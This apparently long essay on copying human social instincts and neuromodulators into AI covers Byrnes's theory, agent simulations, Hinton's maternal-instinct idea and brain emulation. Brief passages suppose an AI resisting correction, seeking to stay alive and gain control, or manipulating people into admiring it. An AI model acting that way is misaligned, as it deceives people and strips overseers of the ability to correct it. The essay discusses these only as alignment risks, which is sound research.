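Byrnes says less about how the brain decides who is a friend, but he suggests that someone who is around when good things happen gradually comes to count as one. An experiment described by USC Dornsife gives this some support. Researchers linked another person's joy to rewards for the participants, who came to care more about that person and still did after the rewards stopped. This fits a lasting change in the friend setting somewhat better than a simple learned association, which should fade once the rewards end. But the effect was subtle, and the association may not have had time to fade.

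In this theory, learned connections store who matters to a person, and the setting acts as a switch. Byrnes guesses that the switch consists of two groups of hypothalamic neurons that inhibit each other, much like the neurons that promote caring for pups and those that promote attacking them. A neuromodulator could push the balance one way or the other, but the state itself would be a pattern of firing rather than a chemical.

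One reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for a wounded enemy soldier, or envy a friend who wins a prize. Byrnes replied that the friend-or-enemy setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from the uniform to the wound, and that envy is frustrated craving rather than a social instinct. These answers are plausible, but a setting that flips so quickly could explain almost any mixture of feelings. Byrnes acknowledges the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. He also doubts that psychology experiments could settle the question, because he could explain either result.

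Animal experiments could test the theory better. Byrnes cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. If researchers found the neurons that carry the friend-or-enemy setting, they could switch that setting and see whether a rat that had freed its companion now worked to keep it trapped. That would be striking because Byrnes has found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rivals, apart from fixed behaviours such as threats and attacks.

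### Neuromodulators in the model

Byrnes's diagrams show circuits, but he also gives several neuromodulators tentative roles. He thinks dopamine probably carries the signals that train the short-term predictors. Acetylcholine may help direct involuntary attention and set the learning rate, the role Doya also gave it. Arousal, one of the three terms in the formula, depends on the locus coeruleus, the main source of noradrenaline, whose activity can rise and fall within half a second.

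Neuropeptides also matter to Byrnes's picture of the hypothalamus. He has written that its most important substructure is invisible under a microscope because it consists of groups of neurons that differ in which neuropeptides they make and respond to. Activating one such group makes an animal eat more and reduces its fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain, all of which make sense for an animal short of food. Byrnes thinks peptides are good for broadcasting this kind of message to a whole region but useless for fast, detailed computation.

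When a reader asked Byrnes why his introductory series covered dopamine but not serotonin, he answered that serotonin does different things in different places, and that none of them is particularly relevant to alignment. The reader suggested that serotonin might make people patient. Byrnes replied that patience can serve good or bad goals, such as looking after a friend or torturing a victim.

That argument works well for patience, although even patience can affect which goal a person pursues. It works less well for the other effects researchers have attributed to serotonin. In Crockett's experiment, citalopram made people demand more money to give electric shocks to a stranger or to themselves. This change doesn't serve all goals equally, because it gives avoiding pain more weight relative to making money.

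A similar change in Byrnes's circuit could reverse a decision. Suppose a plan would please one friend by 0.8 and hurt another by 0.5, with arousal at 1 and a setting of +0.5 for both. The total reward is 0.4 − 0.25, or +0.15, so the plan seems worthwhile. If pain counted 1.7 times as much, the factor by which citalopram raised the price of a shock, the total would be 0.4 − 0.425, or −0.025, and the plan would no longer seem worthwhile.

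Byrnes could reply that the evidence is weak. Crockett's result came from a single dose, and Langley and colleagues found no effect on moral judgment after weeks of treatment. He could add that programmers can choose how much weight an AI gives to pain without knowing anything about serotonin. That reply seems right, but it implies that the weight matters. Serotonin research would then help show how much weight people give to pain and what changes it, even if the AI contains nothing like serotonin.

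### Copying functions instead of molecules

An AI has no receptors, so adding a variable called "oxytocin" to its code would do nothing until a programmer specified which parts of the system read it and how they respond. That specification would serve as a receptor map. Software can perform dopamine's best-known function without the molecule, since temporal difference learning calculates a reward prediction error with ordinary arithmetic. Computer scientists developed that algorithm before anyone linked it to dopamine.

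Copying function by function also makes sense because molecules and functions don't correspond one-to-one. Serotonin has different effects at different receptors, so a designer who set out to "add serotonin" would have to choose among many effects. Voles can form bonds without the oxytocin receptor that usually helps them, so a designer who wanted attachment might not need an equivalent of oxytocin.

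If the evidence about neuromodulators holds up, though, a list of rewards isn't a complete specification of human social instincts. Designers would also need to know the state variables, what sets each one, how long it lasts and what it may change. A partial specification, combining Byrnes's proposals with findings from mice and people, might look like this:

| State variable | What sets it | How long it lasts | What it may change |
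|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | How much seems to be at stake | Often a second or less | The size of social rewards |
| Friend-or-enemy setting | Past experience and current attention | Seconds, though the memories behind it can last for years | Whether someone's pleasure feels good or bad |
| Learning rate for others' feelings | Whether attention is on one's own body | A fraction of a second | What the predictor learns, but not its current output |
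| Weight on pain | Unclear, but serotonin may affect it | Probably hours after one dose of citalopram | How pain trades off against money |
| Readiness to care for young | Pregnancy hormones, in mice | At least a month after birth | The connections themselves |

The last column matters most for safety, and a designer needn't copy it exactly. Byrnes would leave schadenfreude and provocation out of an AI, which in the formula means keeping the friend-or-enemy setting at zero or above. At zero, the AI would be indifferent to an enemy's suffering, which is better than enjoying it but still dangerous. A designer might also limit how much scarcity affects the AI's concern for people. Hunger can make a virgin mouse attack pups, and an AI that copied this effect might care less about people when it ran short of computing power.

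### Agents that feel each other's hunger

Researchers have tried small pieces of this in simulations. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained simple agents whose only reward came from keeping their energy near a target. In the simplest version, one agent had food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that couldn't get any itself. A fed agent had a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the simulation restarted if either agent stayed hungry for ten steps in a row.

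Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that had the food. The first could neither see its partner's energy level nor gain from improving it. The second could only see it. The third couldn't see it, but its partner's hunger added to its own discomfort with a weight of 0.5. The fourth could see the energy level and also shared the discomfort. Only the third and fourth learned to keep their partners fed. The third passed food often and indiscriminately, while the fourth passed it more selectively, when its partner was hungry.

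A short calculation shows why seeing the partner's need wasn't enough. Hunger adds about 2.9 units to an agent's discomfort. A fed agent that passes food to a hungry partner has a 10% chance of becoming hungry itself, which adds about 0.29 units of expected discomfort. If the agent gives its partner's discomfort a weight of 0.5, relieving the partner's hunger is worth about 1.47 units, well above the 0.29 it risks. With a weight of 0, relieving that hunger is worth nothing to the agent, however clearly it sees the need. Counting only these immediate effects, the agent should share when the weight is above 0.1. A negative weight would make it prefer a hungry partner.

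Yoshida and Man describe helpful behaviour as emerging from this setup, but they wrote the concern for the partner into the reward themselves, and the agents learned how to act on it. The experiment still clearly shows that an AI can have exact information about what someone needs and no reason to provide it.

Another experiment was closer to Byrnes's theory. The agent could see only an outward expression that depended on its partner's energy, a bit like a face, rather than the energy itself. It first learned to interpret its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner's. On a small grid where the agent had to fetch and carry the food, pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent could read its partner but didn't share its discomfort, and between 2,600 and 2,800 steps when it also shared its discomfort. Pairs with shared discomfort lasted more than 1,100 steps even when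 the agent hadn't learned to read expressions, and Yoshida and Man don't yet know why.

This method worked partly because both agents produced expressions in the same way. A real AI would differ from people much more than one agent differed from the other, so it might learn very little about human pain from its own internal states. Byrnes's approach has the same problem, since his predictor learns about feelings from its own body.

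Choosing the guilt weight is another problem. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to derive one from human data. They used a public dataset of 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 gamble, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness. The weight, 1.118, was how much more a person's happiness fell after a partner's bad outcome when the person had made the choice than when the partner had.

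Mehta and Shah then trained pairs of agents on similar gambles. When an agent's risky choice left its partner with less than the gamble's average payoff, the agent received a penalty equal to the shortfall times the weight.

| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |
| People in the dataset | 48% |

The agents with the human-derived weight came closest to people, but this was probably luck. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so the data were compatible with any weight from about −13 to +16, including no guilt at all (p = 0.44). The weight also measures points of happiness per bad outcome, while the agents multiplied it by the size of a lost payoff, so there is no obvious reason for the number to carry over. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once. They acknowledge that the weight wasn't statistically significant and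 treat it as a starting assumption.

Although the paper's subtitle calls the method neurally grounded, the weight came from happiness ratings, not brain scans. Better data could fix some of these problems, but a fixed weight would still not capture any changes in guilt between states, such as those Kanen and colleagues reported after lowering tryptophan.

### Whether adults' values come from drives or culture

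Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks adult values are mostly learned concepts. On this view, people absorb ideas such as fairness and loyalty from their culture, largely through language, and the cortex stores them in a web of associations. Praise and punishment then attach good or bad feelings to them. Innate drives dominate when someone is starving or in danger, but a person whose basic needs are met decides what they should do mainly from what they have learned.

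If Millidge is right, AI developers may not need to copy the hypothalamus. A system that learns from enough human writing would pick up human concepts of right and wrong, and the remaining difficulty would be getting it to act on them reliably. Millidge attributes many of the most dangerous human traits, such as the pursuit of power and status, to innate drives, so leaving those drives out could even make the system safer.

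Millidge's theory accounts for some things better than Byrnes's does. Genes can't explain why someone becomes a vegetarian after reading a book, and people's moral views differ greatly between cultures. But someone can know a moral concept without caring about it, as seems to have been true of Koenigs's patients with frontal damage. Millidge's theory allows for this, since it also requires something to attach feelings to concepts. Byrnes and Millidge disagree mostly about how much innate drives shape adult values, and Millidge accepts that their influence is significant.

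Marblestone sides more with Byrnes. He argues that AI researchers have largely mastered a learning system's architecture and learning rule but have neglected its third main ingredient, the signals that train it. Survival alone couldn't serve as the training signal, because an animal that died couldn't learn from it, so evolution produced many intermediate rewards, such as those for play, exploration and company. Even fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that they use many separate teaching signals.

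Marblestone says that Byrnes's theory isn't fully worked out, and that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not help anyone steer a superintelligence. Byrnes expects AI developers to move from large language models to systems that learn more like brains. Marblestone thinks the theory will have little to offer AI safety if they never need to make that move.

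### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* that Hinton proposed this at a conference in Las Vegas that August. Hinton argued that any smart AI will try to stay alive and gain more control, so people shouldn't count on dominating it. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

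Hinton said he didn't know how to do this technically, according to Entrepreneur, but he has kept making the case for it, including on Canadian radio in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn the idea into a research programme, in which scientists would compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

Research on mice suggests that a maternal instinct has more than one part to copy. Caring for pups and refraining from attacking them are partly separate, and a mouse's hormones and experience affect both. An AI with only the caring instinct might look after people well until something triggered an attack. Human mothers also often overrule their children, and usually favour them over other people's children. Hinton presumably wants AI to have a mother's devotion without the favouritism, a combination no animal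 has.

He also argues that most caring AIs wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. That seems plausible, but the same argument applies to an instinct that is slightly wrong. An AI that cared mainly about keeping people safe and calm might resist any attempt to make it respect their freedom.

### What could go wrong with a copy

Byrnes doesn't recommend copying human instincts exactly. An AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed, so the same drives could produce different values. He also rejects the idea that raising an AI in a loving family would be enough. He thinks the future he is preparing for would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for plans that might make that less likely.

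Byrnes worries that sympathy alone would lead a powerful AI to maximise pleasant feelings, perhaps by putting everyone on a heroin drip. In people, the wish for approval counteracts this, because most of us would be ashamed to drug our friends against their will. But an AI that wanted approval might manipulate people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that it could instead take pride in being honest and helpful, as some people do even when nobody is watching. He thinks this is possible but wouldn't happen automatically, and he doesn't know how strong the AI's sympathy and its wish for approval should each be.

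*Social drives 1* explains that sympathy makes it uncomfortable to see a friend suffer, and that people can relieve this discomfort by helping, but also by thinking about something else, deciding that the friend deserves it, or persuading themselves that the friend is fine. An AI with the same drive might learn the same ways to avoid helping. An AI that detects people by crude cues might make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

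A reader of the forum post *Neuroscience and Alignment* raised a broader objection, comparing the brain's moral reasoning to a puddle that fits its hole perfectly. The reader argued that human values fit human circumstances because those circumstances keep shaping them, and that the same reasoning in a brain hundreds of times larger might take a different shape. The post's author replied that most people would still not want to kill their friends and family, and that working out which conditions keep values stable is a technical problem. Neuromodulators make that problem harder because the conditions include the brain's chemical states as well as its surroundings. An AI could enter states that no human brain has ever been in, such as constant high arousal.

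Copying only the social instincts also works only if they can be separated from the rest of the brain. The post's author hopes that a fairly clean set of brain mechanisms generates human values, and that researchers could understand it without understanding everything else. The hypothalamic neurons for parental care fit this hope, but evidence from brain injury weakens it, since damage in many different places can change how people treat one another. If no such set exists, the author thinks the only AIs with human values would be emulations of whole human brains.

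## Emulating a brain without its neuromodulators

Researchers who copied a whole human brain into a computer would not have to find the mechanisms behind compassion and guilt, because a good enough copy would contain them. But most brain models so far copy the wiring and leave out the neuromodulators. A human brain copied that way might keep the person's memories and intelligence but lose much of what the person cared about.

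### How an emulation would work

Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2025, distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the diary model could write tenderly about a brother without containing anything that works like concern for him.

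To make an emulation, researchers would first record as much activity as they could from the living brain. They would then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The researchers would annotate the resulting map with details such as cell types and transmitters, convert it into equations and run them as a simulation. Finally, they would compare the model's activity and behaviour with the original's.

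Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. The largest piece that researchers have mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Recent zebrafish projects spent about $100 to reconstruct each neuron. At that price, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

Some people still hope that emulation will lead to AI that is easier to align, because its architecture would mirror our own. Developers could copy human values without understanding them or writing them down. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues more generally that an emulation would be as realistic as a brain and as easy to manipulate as a program.

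Critics doubt that emulation will work. Their main complaint, according to Schons (2025) in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, is that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. Critics also point to the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent brain, and several of whose goals proved harder to reach than expected.

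Even a successful emulation might not be safe. An accurate copy of a spiteful person would be spiteful, and a kind person might behave differently after becoming a thousand fast copies. A slightly inaccurate copy could be worse, because it might know right from wrong but lack empathy and guilt, like Koenigs's patients with frontal damage, and it could still seem normal in conversation.

### What a scan can show

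*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's online summary (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists minimum requirements for an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses and distinguish cell types. It must also represent each neuron as at least a single point and run on the timescale of spikes. The requirements don't include neuromodulation, so a model could meet them without simulating it.

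Their definition of a whole brain is also loose. It requires only 95% of the neurons and 95% of the volume, so a model of a human brain could leave out about four billion neurons. That is many times the number of cells that release dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. Nobody would leave those cells out on purpose, but the percentage of neurons in a model is a poor measure of how much of the brain's chemistry it includes.

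Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the minimum doesn't make an emulation faithful. In their full report, they also grade models on neuromodulation, from none to several interacting systems with feedback. They conclude that models still largely omit it, and that a central question remains unresolved: which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

Expansion microscopy could show some of what electron microscopes miss, including the locations of receptors and ion channels. Researchers make preserved tissue swell until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they label particular proteins. The method has reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres, enough for dense reconstruction of mouse cortex. With labels for the right receptors, it could produce a receptor map and a connectome from the same brain.

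Modellers would still have to work out what the labelled proteins do. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a machine-learning system on pieces of tissue that researchers have both imaged and recorded, under different drugs and chemical conditions. The system would then estimate from images alone how cells and synapses behave. The paired data needed for training don't yet exist on the scale required.

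Kording and colleagues accept that a static scan can't show neuromodulator levels at the moment of preservation. But labels for receptors, the enzymes that make neuromodulators and the proteins that take them back up could indicate how a neuron's behaviour is likely to shift between states. A synapse's strength may be harder to infer, because the number of receptors doesn't determine it. Some relevant chemical changes to proteins may also be harder to detect, because they may be invisible to current labels or disappear after death.

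Losing the momentary levels of neuromodulators might not matter much if lasting structures can restore them, as they probably do after operations that halt the brain's activity. An emulation could also restore them, but only if it included the machinery that makes, releases and removes each neuromodulator.

### A fly brain from wiring alone

Fruit flies provide some of the best evidence about how much a brain's wiring can do without neuromodulators. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) describes a model of 127,400 neurons from one fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the sending neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers adjusted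 only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, fire in every run. With the connection strengths shuffled, it fired in only one of 100 runs. The model also predicted that one group of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae would strongly activate a neuron involved in grooming and that another group would not, although both connect to it directly. Experiments in real flies confirmed this.

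In the largest test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. Over the whole study, 91% of 164 predictions were right. That figure somewhat overstates the model's skill, because most types of neuron don't affect the proboscis. Predicting that none of the 106 would work would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding this test, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still impressive because nobody had trained it on the answers.

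One of the model's clearest failures involved a type of neuron called Usnea. The model predicted that feeding didn't depend on these neurons, but silencing them in real flies disrupted feeding. Interfering with a gene that the neurons need to process neuropeptides had the same effect. So the model may have failed because Usnea sends a chemical signal that the wiring doesn't show.

The model also couldn't be used to test anything that depends on the fly's internal state. Hungry flies extend the proboscis for sugar, and earlier work suggests that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons. In the model, a starving fly and a well-fed one are identical. The model's connections never change, so it can't learn. The neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body were incomplete in the scan, which ruled out tests of walking or flight. Feeding and grooming reflexes are also so different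 from attachment that we could learn very little about whether wiring is enough for values, even from a model that got every reflex right.

### Simulated flies, worms and fish in 2026

Researchers have since connected larger fly models to simulated bodies. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, again without neuromodulation. The simulated flies reached about 30 of 32 odour sources across nine arenas, compared with about six when their connections were scrambled.

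Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this model and found that the wiring contributed less to the fly's behaviour than it had seemed to. A rule written by the researchers steered the fly, and the network supplied only one number, the valence, which determined whether the rule steered it towards an odour or away from it. When Muñoz Arias fixed the valence at +1, intact flies, flies with scrambled connections and flies without the main centre for learning about odours all found between 22 and 25 sources. Minnick and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiment tested how the network produces the valence, not how it computes a turn.

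The valence is the part most relevant to values, because it is the closest thing the simulated fly has to a liking. It is a crude one, since the unadjusted network responded in much the same way to every odour the team tried. Minnick and colleagues changed the valence by adding a dopamine-based rule that weakened certain synapses whenever a punishment signal arrived. A single training episode reduced the valence from 1.41 to about −0.33. All 20 flies had reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards.

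This fits the idea that values are stored in synapses and learned through dopamine, but it doesn't test that idea, because the team built it into the model. They also supplied the punishment signal from outside instead of having the fly's own dopamine neurons produce it. The experiment does show that beforehand, with fixed connections and no teaching signal, the fly would have kept approaching the odour however often it was punished.

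In other experiments, Muñoz Arias modelled a male and a female fly. Their wiring made them extend the proboscis for sugar and resist a push on the leg, but didn't produce coordinated walking or stable flight. Missing neuromodulation is one possible reason. Others are missing electrical junctions, the use of synapse counts to estimate connection strengths, and inaccuracies in the simulated body.

Progress in other animals is limited too. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a model that joins a worm's brain, body and surroundings, but the model covers one kind of behaviour and isn't a complete digital worm. In larval zebrafish, Zanichelli and colleagues report simulations of particular circuits, such as one that helps control the eyes, while work on the full connectome continued. After videos of virtual flies playing computer games spread online, Mineault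 pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody has uploaded a fly and that most demonstrations with available code didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement.

### Three ways to handle neuromodulators

An emulation could leave neuromodulators out, hold them at fixed levels or let them change with events. Nobody has emulated an animal known to have moods or attachments, so every entry in this table is an inference from evidence about living brains and simple models.

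| Design | Learning | Mood | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modulators | Little or none from reward | Flat, if the brain works at all | Loved ones remembered, perhaps with little motivation to help them |
| Modulators frozen at one state | None, or the value of everything drifts the same way | Stuck | Old attachments at a fixed strength, few new ones |
| Modulators that change with events | Possible, but mistakes can become permanent | Varied, but perhaps for the wrong reasons | Can form and fade, perhaps abnormally |

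An emulation that leaves out neuromodulators usually still includes the neurons that release them. Muñoz Arias's models treat a neuron as excitatory unless software predicts that it releases GABA or glutamate. A dopamine neuron would therefore act like an ordinary fast excitatory neuron, which could be worse than removing it.

An emulated adult might cope badly without neuromodulators. Voles born without oxytocin receptors may have compensated as they developed, but an adult's wiring would have developed with the chemicals that the designers left out. The emulation would be more like an adult vole given a drug that blocked every modulator at once. If human circuits depend on modulators as heavily as the lobster's stomach rhythm does, the emulation would function too poorly to be any version of the person, even a cold or selfish one.

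The outcome might be milder. If human circuits only slowed down, as some crabs' circuits did, the emulation might resemble someone with severe Parkinson's disease, with intact memories but little drive to act on them. The woman who cares about her brother could still recognise him and know he was ill, but not phone him. Her connections might still store the attachment. An engineer could check this by adding dopamine and seeing whether her concern returned without relearning.

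Freezing the modulators would avoid the worst of this. The designers would face the difficult decision of which state has authority, then set every neuron's responsiveness to match the state they chose. For a short task, such as answering a few questions, the emulation might behave very much like the original.

Over time, learning would go wrong in a way that depends on the level at which dopamine was frozen. At the background rate, the reward prediction error would always be zero, so the emulation would keep its old likings and never acquire new ones. If dopamine were frozen slightly higher, at a level that signals an error of +0.1, and the learning rate were 0.5, the value of an activity would rise by 0.05 each time the emulation did it. After 20 repetitions, an unrewarding activity would seem as valuable as a cue that reliably predicts a reward of 1, so the emulation would come to love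 whatever it did most often. If dopamine were frozen slightly below the background rate, the emulation would gradually lose interest in everything.

Its mood would be stuck too, which could be cruel if the emulation were conscious and the chosen state were a frightened one. Existing attachments might survive, but their strength couldn't respond to events in the usual way. If the woman learned that her brother was in hospital, she could reason that he needed her, but she wouldn't feel the alarm that would normally make her drop her other plans.

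Simulating modulators that change with events comes closest to how a real brain works, but it requires the most information. The designers would need to know what makes each group of neurons release its chemical, how far the chemical spreads, which cells detect it and how quickly it disappears. A mistake about any of these could change what the emulation wants. If it learned too little from disappointments, for example, it could become a gambler, and correcting its dopamine system afterwards wouldn't immediately stop the gambling.

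An emulation with correct neuromodulators can still learn the wrong associations if the circuit around them is wrong. In the unadjusted network that Minnick and colleagues built, most of the cells that represent odours fired even when there was no odour. Punishment without an odour therefore made the flies avoid the odour later, almost as if the two had been paired. The team then reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength, so that far fewer cells fired without an odour. With the same dopamine rule, the flies now avoided an odour that had accompanied punishment, while punishment alone had no effect. A human emulation with a similar fault might learn to dislike its family because something unpleasant happened while they were out of the room.

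Despite these dangers, of the three designs, only the one with changing modulators could let an emulation go on living roughly as the person would have. Frozen modulators might be safer for brief, supervised use, because the emulation's values would have less opportunity to drift.

### A brain without a body

Even a perfect emulation of the brain would lack some of the signals that control its modulators, because they come from the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* notes that existing maps of the brain omit its interactions with the rest of the body. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones among the signals that an emulation may need to receive from outside.

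When the blood is too salty, the hypothalamus releases vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water and so dilutes the salt. In an emulation without kidneys, vasopressin would not have this effect. If the simulated blood were slightly too salty, the emulated hypothalamus might keep releasing vasopressin indefinitely, which could affect social behaviour. This outcome is speculative, but many feedback loops of this kind run through the body.

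Designers could supply each hormone at a constant, normal level, but that part of the emulation's chemistry would then never change, even if everything inside the brain could. Hormone levels also differ between people and vary with age, illness and time of day. A father whose prolactin or testosterone changed after his child was born might be a different kind of father without the new levels, although evidence that such hormones affect parental care comes mostly from rodents. Removing hunger and sex hormones could also be an improvement by the person's own standards. For example, someone who gets irritable when hungry might be glad never to feel hungry.

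In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after leaving a biological body. They suggest testing an emulation immediately after it starts, so that errors in the copy aren't confused with its reaction to a radically new life. That would work for memory, but a missing hormone might take weeks to have an effect. By then, it would be hard to tell whether an emulated man had stopped calling his children because he lacked a hormone or because he was adjusting to being a computer program.

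### Tampering with an emulation's motives

If an emulation's modulators can change, someone could change them deliberately. An operator who wanted more work from an emulation could adjust its dopamine, and one who wanted it to carry out a harmful order could try weakening its reluctance to hurt people. Drugs can already do this crudely, but they reach the whole body and take time to act. In an emulation, an operator could alter one type of receptor on one group of cells, observe the effect and undo the change. The operator could also run a hundred copies with different settings and keep one that agreed to the order.

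The simulated flies suggest that it might take little tampering to change a motive that depends on one number. Minnick and colleagues fixed the valence at 0 in an intact fly, which then walked normally but reached no odour sources. Fixing it at 1.44 made flies without the learning centre reach all three sources in the arena. Small changes to learning can also have large effects. At one learning rate, trained flies still had a positive valence and all 20 reached the odour, but at a rate three times higher, the valence became negative and none did. Human values surely don't depend on one number, but a few modulators might still influence many of them.

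Leaving neuromodulators out of an emulation would make tampering harder but wouldn't prevent it, because someone with full access could still edit the emulation's connections. Nobody knows which of a person's trillions of synapses to change to make them less loyal to a friend. A modulator's level, by contrast, is a single setting that acts on many cells at once, and decades of drug research offer clues about what it does.

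An emulation that could adjust its own modulators might have good reasons to do so, such as relieving a depression or, as Persson and Savulescu propose for people, strengthening its motivation to do what it already thinks is right. But each change would alter the emulation that makes the next decision. After reducing its grief for a dead friend, it might feel less need to keep in touch with the friend's family, and then see no reason to restore the grief. A long series of small adjustments could leave it in a state the original person would have hated.

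One safeguard would be to require a copy with the original settings to approve any large change. Another would be to keep each modulator within the range recorded in the living person. Neither would stop an attacker who controlled the computer. Linssen and Koene imagine a virus that tortures an emulation until somebody pays a ransom. If the modulators were adjustable, such a virus might be able to produce terror or despair directly, without simulating an injury.

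### Tests for a missing modulator

Linssen and Koene recommend testing an emulation at two levels. Tests of network activity compare measures such as firing rates and spike timing with recordings from biological brains. Behavioural tests cover memory, language, planning, social understanding and the person's own memories. The aim is for the emulation to match the original rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They consider passing these tests necessary but not sufficient.

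Many of these tests would probably not detect a neuromodulator frozen at one level. Someone can define words, recall a wedding or copy a complicated drawing in a single sitting without much change in mood or motivation. Even a ten-minute test of kindness might miss it, because the emulation could answer as the person would have in the state the designers chose.

Before the scan, researchers could give a volunteer the same choices about money, risk and other people's pain when rested, exhausted, hungry and anxious. They could then give the emulation those choices in equivalent situations. If the volunteer's decisions varied but the emulation's never did, the emulation would probably be missing something that responds to those situations.

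Simulating a drug would be a more direct test. The volunteer could take citalopram before the scan and face the choices between money and electric shocks from Crockett's experiment. The emulation would later face the same choices with the drug's effect on its serotonin system simulated. Kording and colleagues propose a similar check for circuits, in which a good model should predict how a drug changes cells' responses. An emulation without serotonin would fail because nothing in it could respond to the drug. The test with a volunteer would need many repetitions because a single dose has a modest effect and one person's choices are noisy.

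Other faults would take weeks to appear. A tester could introduce the emulation to a stranger, arrange regular meetings and see whether it became attached about as quickly as the original person usually did. The tester could also stop rewarding something the emulation enjoyed and check whether its interest faded. The emulation might pass a quick version of the second test by working out what the tester wanted, so it would be better to observe its choices when it didn't know anyone was testing it. That raises a problem of consent, which the volunteer might be able to settle before the scan.

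Testers would also need to check what was producing the right behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained an artificial network to turn activity from a model of a worm's brain into the walking of a fly. A trained component could likewise make an emulation talk lovingly about its family. Testers could guard against this by scrambling the emulation's receptor map and repeating the tests. If the scrambled version did just as well, either the receptor map wasn't needed for those tasks or something else in the program was producing the answers.
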